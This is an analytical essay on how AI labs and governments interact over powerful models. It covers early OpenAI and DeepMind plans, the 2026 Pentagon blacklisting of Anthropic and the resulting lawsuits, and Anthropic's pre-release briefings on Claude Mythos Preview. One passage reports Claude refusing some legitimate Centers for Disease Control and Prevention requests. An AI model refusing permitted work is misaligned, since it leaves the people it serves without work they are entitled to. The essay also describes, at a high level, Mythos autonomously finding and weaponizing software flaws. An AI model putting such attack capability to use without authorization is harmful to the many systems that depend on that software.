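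OpenAI told the New Yorker that this description was "ridiculous". It said that "ideas were batted around at a high level" about how to encourage nations to cooperate, and that nobody took such a plan seriously. Farrow and Marantz told WNYC Studios that the company had also said this was just one of many ideas, and that the discussion had been about giving the technology to the countries, not selling it. It is hard to see how OpenAI would have enriched itself by giving the technology away, so if the company is right about that, Hedley and Clark badly misunderstood the plan.

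They probably did not. The two men describe the plan in similar terms, and the New Yorker says it saw documents from the time showing that executives liked it. But Clark now works for Anthropic, a competitor, and people who remember a meeting as outrageous may forget how tentative it was. The discussion almost certainly went beyond a single brainstorming session, but there is no report that OpenAI ever made an offer to a government. In *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*, a podcast about the article, Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) treated the plan as a national security concern, together with Altman's dealings in the Gulf.

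The Wright brothers also looked for buyers abroad, but only after offering the airplane to their own government, and they already had an airplane to sell. In the summer of 2017, OpenAI's best-known achievement was a program that beat top players at one-on-one matches of the video game Dota 2, so it would have been selling priority access to a technology it did not yet have. An American lab could hardly try to sell such access abroad today, since the administration showed in June 2026 that it would use export controls against a lab's strongest models.

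The staff's reaction may matter more than the plan. Employees had no formal say over the plan, but they had leverage because a lab in 2017 depended on a few dozen researchers who could easily find other jobs. Researchers could use similar leverage to press a lab for or against bringing in the government.

### The Charter's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's best-known commitment about the last stage is in its Charter of April 2018. Brockman had suggested the thinking behind it in his January memo, where he recommended a "better red than dead" outlook. The phrase was a Cold War slogan for people who preferred communist rule to nuclear war. He wrote that OpenAI should be unwilling to destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race".

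Altman sent Musk a draft of the Charter the week before he planned to publish it. In the draft, OpenAI said it was concerned that the late stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions. The draft committed OpenAI to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next 2 years". Musk replied, "Sounds fine".

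The clause leaves OpenAI to judge whether another project shares its values, is careful enough and is close to building AGI. To judge how close the project is, OpenAI would need to know the other lab's private results, which that lab would have little reason to share with a competitor. The clause also applies only when another project is ahead. If OpenAI itself had a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, the clause would not require it to stop, accept help or tell anyone.

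The clause does not mention any government. The closest reference in the draft is a promise to cooperate with "other research and policy institutions". A government program could count as a "project", so OpenAI could cite the clause as a reason to join one. But the draft also commits the company to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power", which an executive who distrusted the White House could cite as a reason not to join.

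The promise was probably easier to keep in its first years. A draft announcement from March 2019 states that OpenAI would merge with a value-aligned organization even if its investors got reduced payouts or none. Investors had to sign agreements that the Charter came before their returns. In 2022 Altman told Musk that the board could cancel all equity if safety required it. OpenAI has since become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Farrow told WNYC Studios that its nonprofit parent holds only about a quarter of it. The company raised about $122 billion in one funding round in 2026, and those investors would have far more to lose if it stopped competing than the few who backed it in 2019.

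### Sutskever's bunker

By 2023 Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was thinking about how to physically protect the people who would build AGI. According to people who were there, he told his team, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," and added that going into it would be optional. Karen Hao reported the remark in *Empire of AI*. Hetzner and Ivanova (2025), in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*, explain that he expected governments everywhere to want the technology so badly that its makers would need protection. Neither he nor OpenAI answered their request for comment, sent outside working hours.

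It is unclear how practical Sutskever meant to be. One researcher who was present told Hao that Sutskever belonged to a group who believed AGI would bring about "a rapture". Still, the remark shows he assumed that governments would learn of AGI before its release, that some might use force to get it, and that OpenAI would still be the one to decide about the release.

A bunker could protect researchers, but the model would run in data centers, which are hard to hide or defend. Marantz told WNYC Studios that one of OpenAI's planned sites, in the United Arab Emirates, will be seven times the size of Central Park. Only a state could defend a site like that against another state, and it would probably want some control over the model in return. An executive who shared Sutskever's fear of foreign governments would therefore have a strong reason to go to his own.

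### DeepMind's single project

Hassabis also compared his work to the Manhattan Project. DeepMind's first office was near the London street crossing where Szilard is said to have thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Mallaby, who interviewed Hassabis for more than 30 hours, recalled in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series* that Hassabis mentioned the location himself and concluded that "we are the new Manhattan Project".

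Hassabis planned to manage the risks of powerful AI by gathering the best developers on a single team, according to *Book review*, a discussion of Mallaby's biography. Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks Hassabis meant to reach AGI first, with Google's resources, and then use the lead to work on safety. Kokotajlo was describing a competitor's plan at second hand, and he relied partly on emails from the Musk lawsuit, written by people who feared Hassabis.

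The plan makes sense only if the leader is far ahead. A lab with a two-year lead, for example, can spend a year testing its system and still finish first. Hassabis therefore had a reason to keep talented people from starting rival projects, and perhaps also to keep quiet about his progress.

Hassabis tried to put the final decisions under outside supervision. As formal safety conditions of its sale to Google in early 2014, DeepMind required a ban on weapons applications and an independent committee to oversee the deployment of AGI, according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026), a summary of an interview. DeepMind's safety board then met at Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, and Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman were among those invited. Both listened to DeepMind's plans and soon afterward backed OpenAI. Mallaby writes in the biography that this angered Hassabis,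 who had invited them in good faith. Musk, however, already thought DeepMind was heading for a dangerous concentration of power.

In effect, DeepMind briefed outsiders on its plans so they could help oversee it, and two of them funded a competitor. Governments seldom start AI companies, so a lab that briefs officials runs less risk of helping a competitor, but officials do leave for jobs at rival labs.

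Hassabis then spent a long time trying to separate DeepMind from Google. These attempts, to which Mallaby devotes a chapter, failed, and DeepMind is still part of Google. In an interview that TBPN Digest summarizes, Mallaby acknowledged that Hassabis has also compromised on military work. If DeepMind's researchers found signs of decisive capability, they would presumably tell Google's management first, and the company would decide whether to inform the US government, the British government or neither.

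Hassabis has also wanted an international body to oversee the final steps to AGI. He compares it to CERN, the particle physics laboratory that its member states jointly fund and govern. The Wire's *The People Who Are Building AI Don't Know What They Are Doing*, a review of the biography, lists this among several failed attempts at governance, along with an independent panel that reviewed DeepMind's health work. Hassabis told Mallaby that he was succeeding as an inventor of AI and failing as its steward. Mallaby attributes much of this failure to a race that now includes China, in which no lab can easily slow down alone.

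A CERN for AGI would require a lab to tell many governments about its work early. States took years to negotiate CERN, and they would have to believe that AGI was coming before paying for a shared laboratory. Telling only Washington might make such a body less likely, because the US government could classify the work. The Army classified the work of the fission physicists, some of whom had hoped to keep atomic research under scientists' control.

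### Funder, customer, threat or overseer

In these plans the government is a funder, a customer, a threat or an overseer, and each role would give a lab different reasons to tell the government about its progress. A lab that wants public funding will approach officials early and has an incentive to exaggerate, as Altman may have done in 2017. That motive has weakened now that private investors supply more money than OpenAI's founders expected to need. A lab that treats states as customers will tell them enough to make them want the product but will keep control of it. Labs still do much of their ordinary business with governments this way, though they can no longer freely choose which countries to sell to.

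A lab that regards governments as a threat will want to stay quiet until it is safe from them. If it mainly fears Chinese spies, it will probably turn to the US government before the model is finished, but if it mainly fears the White House, it may wait until officials find out for themselves.

Only a lab that wants an overseer has a reason to tell the government before the last step and to accept a refusal. Both groups of founders wanted some check on whoever held AGI, and they spent years designing boards and committees to provide it. But they preferred to be overseen by people they had chosen themselves or by an international body that did not exist. None is on record proposing that the lab go to its own elected government first and let it decide. Brockman's "Government project" comes closest, but he did not know when it would happen.

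## Security partnerships and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government became a customer before it took on any of the other roles the founders had imagined for it. In June 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave OpenAI an agreement worth up to $200 million, and in July it made agreements of the same size with Anthropic, Google and Musk's company xAI. Even the full amount was small compared with what the labs raised from investors, and the agreements mattered more as a way to start working with the military. Seven months later the Pentagon set out to remove Anthropic from its systems, in a dispute over who decides what a model may do once the government has it.

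### Ties built by 2025

Anthropic had gone furthest in working with the government. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed with the General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, to supply Claude Gov to all three branches of government. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CBS News (*Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*) that his company was the first to put its models on the government's classified cloud. OpenAI had a version of ChatGPT for government agencies.

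The labs also recruited former security officials. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the NSA, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Anthropic set up a national security advisory council in August 2025, and its members included David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA. They would know which officials to contact about an alarming model. A board member would have a good chance of hearing about one early, though an outside adviser might not.

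### What a contract gives the state

A contract of this kind gives the state use of a finished model. Anthropic delivers the model to the Pentagon or to a contractor such as Palantir, which makes data and intelligence software for the military. The Pentagon and the cloud companies that host the model then test it without Anthropic's supervision before approving it for use. From then on, Anthropic cannot read the military's prompts, alter the model or switch it off. The model stays the same until Anthropic trains a new one and the Pentagon installs it. Anthropic's usage policy, which limits what customers may do, formally binds the military, but the company has no technical means of enforcing it.

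The state therefore has almost complete control of its own copy. But it learns little about what the lab is training next and has no say in it. A lab could supply most of the Pentagon's AI and still keep a much stronger model to itself.

A lab's training choices affect government users regardless of what the contract allows. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Nothing in the court record suggests that the agency suspected malice, but the government's lawyers later brought up the incident repeatedly.

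### From "all lawful uses" to the blacklist

In the fall of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform that gives military staff access to commercial AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic it had to drop all its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that fire without human involvement. Its terms for the military already permitted offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. Amodei told CBS News that the company accepted 98% or 99% of what the Pentagon wanted to do, and that as far as he knew nobody in the field had run into the two limits.

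Amodei spent three months exchanging emails and draft contracts with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. The emails were polite, but two incidents from this period later became evidence against the company. At a meeting on December 4, by Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. They may have meant this as a concession, but Michael later described it as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain".

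The other incident followed the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes press reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the operation. Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive's questions about a sensitive mission abroad had raised "material doubts" about whether the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

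On January 9 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. When he met Amodei on February 24, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and from anyone affiliated with the Pentagon. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense, to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

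The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the other implies that it is essential. Hegseth never invoked the Act. He had other vendors available, so he had little need to take on the legal fight that would have followed.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access Hegseth wanted. The Pentagon told CBS News that it had agreed in principle to both restrictions. Amodei said the Pentagon only appeared to concede, because its drafts contained phrases such as "if the Pentagon deems it appropriate".

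More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that relied on it six months to do so. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation and barred everyone who did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defense. A few hours later, the United States and Israel began airstrikes on Iran (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says ‘we are patriotic Americans’*).

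The formal paperwork came afterward. Michael dated his four-page justification March 2, and Hegseth signed the determination the next day. By then the State Department, the Treasury and other agencies had begun removing Claude, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had turned down a request to use it. On March 4 Michael, who had just called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat", emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." The judge in California later inferred that the government would have quietly made a deal after publicly punishing the company.

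### OpenAI's deal and the response of the labs' staff

Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own agreement to put models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Altman said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. But OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard, and its limits relied on existing law and on technical safeguards that OpenAI would run itself. Anthropic had wanted the contract to rule out some uses even if they were lawful. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" and said much of its messaging was lies. Amodei had a commercial reason to criticize OpenAI, which had just taken Anthropic's customer, but the two companies' positions did differ.

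Some OpenAI employees sided with Anthropic. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* includes a brief supporting Anthropic from OpenAI and Google employees, writing in their personal capacities. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies argued that the government's actions would discourage open debate among those best placed to see how the technology could go catastrophically wrong. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees also signed an open letter urging their leaders to keep the same two limits.

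In 2017 OpenAI's leaders dropped the countries plan after several employees talked about quitting. This time the company kept its contract, though the criticism had some effect. Altman conceded within days that OpenAI had rushed the announcement, and the company added wording on domestic surveillance. But OpenAI had grown far larger since 2017, and a few dozen researchers could no longer decide whether it worked with the military.

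Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, warned in March that the government would nationalize AI companies' technology if they took away white-collar jobs and also refused to serve the military. Karp's business relies on military contracts and needs suppliers who do not refuse such work. Still, Hegseth had just threatened Anthropic with a milder measure, the Defense Production Act, which would have left the company in private hands but taken away its right to set terms.

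### Who should decide

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. In his view, those decisions belong to the president and the American people, not to "unelected tech executives". Pentagon officials also told Axios that terms like mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons were too nebulous to plan around. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank allied with Trump, Thayer (2026) argues that a vendor may criticize the government and decline its business, but creates operational uncertainty if it supplies a critical system and reserves control over its lawful uses.

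Amodei replied that the law had fallen behind the technology. The government can lawfully buy bulk data that private firms have collected about Americans, including their locations and political affiliations. This mattered less when nobody could analyze so much data, but AI can now turn it into profiles of individuals, a use Congress never considered when it left the purchases legal. He also said current models were too unreliable to fire weapons without a human, and that nobody had worked out who would be accountable if one person commanded 10 million drones. He did not rule out autonomous weapons forever and said Anthropic had offered to help prototype them.

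The CBS interviewer pointed out that Boeing does not tell the military what to do with its aircraft. Amodei answered that generals understand aircraft, which have been around for a long time, but AI changes too quickly for them to judge what it can reliably do. He agreed that a private company and the Pentagon should not settle such questions between themselves, and he wanted Congress to act. He thought that until it did, a company could decline to sell and the Pentagon could buy from someone else.

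The surveillance example is Anthropic's best argument. Hegseth's appeal to the American people is weak when the disputed use is spying on them and Congress has never voted on it. His case is stronger on weapons, because although a company is a good judge of whether its model can tell a soldier from a civilian, how much error to accept in a war is a military and political question. Both sides were arguing about a product that competitors also sold.

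### Two designations, two courts

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. The narrower law, from 2010, defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin, in California, blocked the designation under that law and the wider bans in March, and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it in public. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to bar contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

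By then, little of the evidence of danger remained. Michael had first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but the government later dropped that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version before delivering it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California took this as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms on February 27 would not have saved the company. An official who distrusts a lab's motives would have the same worry about its next model whatever the contract said.

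The other law, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Challenges to it go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, which declined in April to suspend the designation. The judges weighed the military's needs during a war against what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

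On September 25 the court upheld the designation two to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had said it had no kill switch. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the military could not keep using an old one forever. It rejected the free speech claim because, in its view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI.

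Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as covering only deliberate subversion, because it appears in a list with words like "sabotage". She thought the law did not apply to a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

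Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The petition was still pending when he wrote on November 20. Unless the court grants it and reverses the ruling, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of its contractors' defense work.

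### What a lab could learn from it

Refusing the Pentagon cost Anthropic money, though how much is unclear. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with worries about the blacklisting, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that if all the measures took effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and related customers, and several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Yet on the day of the announcement, Amodei had called the designation's impact "fairly small".

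Amodei was reassuring customers in February, while in court the company had to prove harm. The two statements also describe different things. The designation alone covers only defense work, while Hegseth announced a ban that he said covered everything contractors did. Lin's injunction stopped the broader ban, and by June investors valued Anthropic at almost $1 trillion. Some damage may last. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers at one firm advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, which goes further than the appeals court's ruling requires.

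A lab could also conclude that supplying the government invites demands from it. Hegseth cared about Anthropic's restrictions because the military already relied on Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Michael as saying it had been a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model". In March the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days, until the start of September, to remove Claude. On September 10 Michael said about 90% of the work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month. The military now uses models from several companies, so the next lab to refuse it will have less leverage.

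The dependence also gave Anthropic some protection. During the dispute, a defense official told Axios that the talks continued only because "these guys are that good". Amodei said officers had told him that losing Claude would set them back by six months or a year. That estimate was probably too high. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said the change had no operational impact (Stan 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*), and Michael said that users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT. Neither man had any reason to admit to problems, but by the fall the Pentagon was using OpenAI's and xAI's models instead.

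The two courts' rulings suggest different causes for the government's action. If Lin is right that Anthropic's public criticism provoked it, a lab that refuses quietly might escape punishment, whereas the appeals court's view implies that the refusal was enough. The appeals court's reasoning also makes it risky to build limits into a model through training, since the judges treated training as a way for a vendor to manipulate its product. Labs that want to supply the military therefore have a reason to accept its terms at the start, and labs that will not accept them may prefer to stay out of classified work.

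The dispute did not stop Anthropic from sharing knowledge with other parts of the government. An administration official told Axios in April that every agency except the Pentagon wanted the company's tools, and the NSA used Mythos Preview despite the designation. A lab could take this as a reason to brief civilian departments and avoid the Pentagon. That would work only while the White House allowed it, and in February Trump had cut off the civilian departments too.

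The dispute was also an easy case for the state because it could replace Claude, which it could not do with a model that had decisive capability. The Pentagon would have no other vendor to go to, as Amodei suggested it do in this dispute, and the lab's refusal would amount to the veto that Hegseth complained about. Blacklisting the company would deprive the military of what it most wanted, so officials would probably turn to the Defense Production Act or to the nationalization that Karp predicted. A lab that foresaw this would want to agree on terms before the government knew how strong the model was. But officials would be unlikely to give up uses of a system that nobody had described to them, and once the lab described it, they would have strong reason to threaten compulsion.

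## Claude Mythos Preview: a lab briefs officials before release

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview less than six weeks after refusing the Pentagon's terms, and it had already told parts of the government about the model. This is the closest known case to the choice that a lab near decisive capability would face, because Anthropic had discovered a strategically important skill in an unreleased model and no federal law required it to tell the government.

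### What the model could do

Claude Mythos Preview's skill at hacking came from the same general improvements that every other lab is pursuing, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Anthropic did not build the model for that purpose. Anthropic's April 7 announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes some of the flaws the model found. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another had been in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to give an ordinary user complete control of a machine. It found nearly all of these flaws without human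 guidance.

The model also turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 working attacks, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026). The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that Mythos succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises and was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network.

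Such flaws matter to states because banks, hospitals, power grids and armies depend on much of the same software. The NSA has built hacking tools that exploit them. In 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers published some of those tools. Attackers later used the code in WannaCry and NotPetya, two of the most damaging cyberattacks of recent years (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*). Now a private company could produce such attacks in bulk. Paul Lyons, a senior Pentagon official for cyber policy, said on May 14 that this would "fundamentally" change warfare, MeriTalk reported. At the time, his department was still in court defending its decision to blacklist Anthropic.

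### From first use to wider access

The main dates, all in 2026, are these:

- **February 24:** Anthropic made an early version available to its staff, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). For the first time, the company had held a 24-hour review beforehand to check that a model would not damage its internal systems. Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum the same day.
- **Late March:** Anthropic accidentally exposed a draft blog post about the model through a misconfigured publishing system.
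- **March 29:** Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately warning top officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year.
- **About March 31:** Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned Amodei, Altman and other chief executives about AI security. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026) places the call a week before the release.
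- **April 7:** Anthropic announced the model and Project Glasswing, a program that gave selected organizations access so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. That day Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, urged bank executives to use the model on their systems, according to Cook, Bleiberg and Murphy, in *Anthropic, Trump officials meet to discuss Mythos AI model access*.
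- **Week of April 13:** Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, publicly confirmed that the company had briefed the Trump administration, as Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) reported.
- **April 17:** Amodei met Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, to discuss the government's use of Mythos and Anthropic's security practices. Both sides called the meeting productive, Axios reported.
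- **June 2:** Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organizations.
- **October 6:** Anthropic opened an expanded program through which qualified security professionals can apply for its most capable models, by then including Mythos 5.1.

### How long officials waited

Anthropic has not published the date of its first briefing. The system card mentions none, and the April announcement says only that the company had been in "ongoing discussions" with US officials. The earliest dated report of a warning came 33 days after staff began using the model, so the first officials had been told by then. Before staff began using it, Anthropic had seen early signs during training that suggested very strong general capabilities. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher whom Anthropic pays to attack its models, tried Mythos in February and was staggered by what it could do, according to OODA Loop's *How Anthropic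 Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild*.

The first warning may have come well before March 29. Nolan wrote on April 10 that Anthropic had warned officials at least a month earlier, but she cited an Axios story published only 12 days before her own. QOSHE's *Anthropic’s Mythos puts DC, Wall Street on high alert* (2026) reports that the White House stepped up its response within days of learning about the model. If the call with Vance was part of that response, the White House probably learned about the model in late March.

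Anthropic said on April 7 that many of its partners had been using the model "for several weeks", which means that some had it by the middle of March. Unless officials also knew about it by then, private companies were using the model before the government had heard of it.

The leak came only days before the Axios story, so Anthropic might have started warning officials because the news was already out. The contacts more likely began earlier, since that would have been a quick reaction, but Anthropic could settle the order of events by publishing the date of its first warning.

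A month's delay did little harm in this case. The same delay would matter far more if a lab's models were speeding up its own research, because the lab might have a much stronger system by the time officials understood the first one.

### Who heard and who got the model

Anthropic said it had spoken to agencies including CISA and CAISI, but declined to tell The Verge (2026) which senior officials it had briefed. According to TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs*, the White House also received a briefing on Mythos, and Vance, who had championed deregulating AI, became more worried afterward.

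| Body | Told before April 7? | Access by late April? |
|---|---|---|
| CISA | Yes | No |
| CAISI | Yes | Reportedly testing the model |
| NSA | Not public | Yes |
| Treasury | Not public | No, still negotiating |
| UK AI Security Institute | Not public | Yes, and it had published an evaluation |
| Project Glasswing partners | Yes | Yes, many of them since March |

Project Glasswing had 11 named partners besides Anthropic, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and more than 40 others that Anthropic did not name. One source told Axios that the NSA was among the unnamed ones. JPMorgan could therefore look for security flaws in its own systems while the Treasury was still asking for access. Google, which owns one of Anthropic's main competitors, also got the model before the agency that helps protect American power plants.

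The practical case for starting with companies was that Microsoft and Apple can repair their own operating systems, which CISA cannot do for them. But utilities and hospitals look to CISA to tell them which repairs are urgent, and CISA could do that better if it knew firsthand what the model could find.

CISA's exclusion may not have been Anthropic's choice. The company told Platformer that it had offered to help the government evaluate Mythos, but it was unclear whether the government had accepted. Axios reported that CISA was short of staff and that its acting director had just told Congress its resources were "more limited than I would like". On April 17 Axios listed CISA among the agencies testing the model, but a few days later it reported that CISA had no access.

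Other agencies had trouble too. On April 14 the government's chief information officer, Gregory Barbaccia, wrote that the White House budget office was preparing protections that could let agencies use Mythos. Eight weeks later, agency technology leaders still lacked clear White House direction on how to get it, according to *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026). A lab can brief a government in a few meetings, but the government may not be ready to act on what it learns.

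Anthropic's first private warnings gave the government at least notice, and it also fully briefed officials on the model's offensive and defensive abilities. The system card lists unnamed "government organizations" among the outside testers, so Anthropic also granted access for testing before the announcement. The NSA could use the model for its own work as well, but only as a customer. None of this gave the government a say in Anthropic's decisions about the release.

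### The White House objects

In late April Anthropic wanted to add about 70 organizations, which would have brought the total from roughly 50 to 120. The White House told the company it opposed the plan.

One of the White House's reasons was the risk of misuse. On the day of the announcement, a small group from a private online forum gained unauthorized access to Mythos, so officials had reason to doubt that Anthropic could control a larger program. The other reason was computing power. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits* reports that David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, and other officials thought Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors and worried that more users would slow down the government's own work with the model. Futurism's *Myth or Mythos* reports that Anthropic denied this. In raising this second concern, the White House was acting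 more as a customer protecting its own access than as an overseer.

Anthropic declined to comment publicly and seems to have complied for a time, announcing no expansion for about five weeks. Then, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it announced that it was adding about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, twice as many as the White House had objected to. The company said it had first worked closely for several weeks with the US government, its own partners and the security industry. This suggests officials had dropped their objection or won changes to the plan, but neither side has published what they agreed.

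At about the time of the expansion, Anthropic also withdrew access from the global telecom company whose alleged Chinese ties had worried the White House. By June, officials had something close to the power to block a release, at least for individual users. They gained it by objecting, and Anthropic, which had not offered them that power in April, gave way at least in part. Later that month, an export directive made such cooperation compulsory.

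### Why Anthropic told them

The most favorable explanation is that Anthropic acted on principle. Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026), an editorial, praised the company for a "public-spirited process". Anthropic gave up sales by restricting the model and committed up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Its safety framework did not require these restrictions.

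Anthropic also had a habit of telling officials about AI security risks. It had agreed in 2024 to let CAISI test its models, and in late 2025 it disclosed that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used AI agents to attack about 30 targets. Both came before the Pentagon blacklisted the company, so it would probably have briefed somebody about Mythos even if it had been on good terms with the administration.

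But the company's principles did not include letting officials decide. Jonathan Iwry, of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Nolan the most striking thing was how much everyone relied on a few private actors who do not answer to the public.

Anthropic also had a lot to gain. It was suing the government and had hired Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm with ties to Trump. Mythos gave the administration a reason to make peace, and a source close to the negotiations told Axios that going without the model would be "grossly irresponsible" and "a gift to China". Axios reported that within about three weeks of the announcement, the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the supply chain designation. Clark called the Pentagon's case a narrow contracting dispute that should not hold up talks on national security, according to Best AI Tools' *Anthropic co-founder confirms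 company briefed Trump administration on restricted Mythos AI model* (2026).

These gains do not prove that Anthropic briefed officials in order to get them, and they were limited, since the Pentagon kept its designation. Silence would also have been risky, because officials already distrusted the company. If they had first learned about Mythos from the leaked draft, or from an attack that used it, they would have had a much better argument for treating Anthropic as a danger.

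A third possibility is that Anthropic needed the state because only the state could organize a defense on the necessary scale. This explanation has some merit. Bessent and Powell summoned the heads of the largest banks to Washington at short notice (Bloomberg Government, *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI*), which a software company cannot do. Vance could put the chief executives of rival labs on a single call and tell them to work together.

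Yet private companies did most of the repair work. By June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic said the main difficulty had become checking, reporting and fixing them. If Anthropic had briefed the government mainly to get help with coordination, it would presumably have pushed hard to involve CISA from the start. The published accounts show that it briefed CISA and offered help, but not that it pushed for CISA's involvement.

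Anthropic probably briefed officials because it was used to doing so and thought it right, and the lawsuit gave it another reason that spring. The case is therefore weak evidence of what a lab without that habit or a dispute to settle would do.

### Was the danger overstated?

Some analysts thought the restricted release was marketing. Sacks, a frequent critic of Anthropic, said people had to ask whether its warnings were "part of their Chicken Little routine", but he concluded that this one was "more on the real side" (Boak and O'Brien, 2026, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*).

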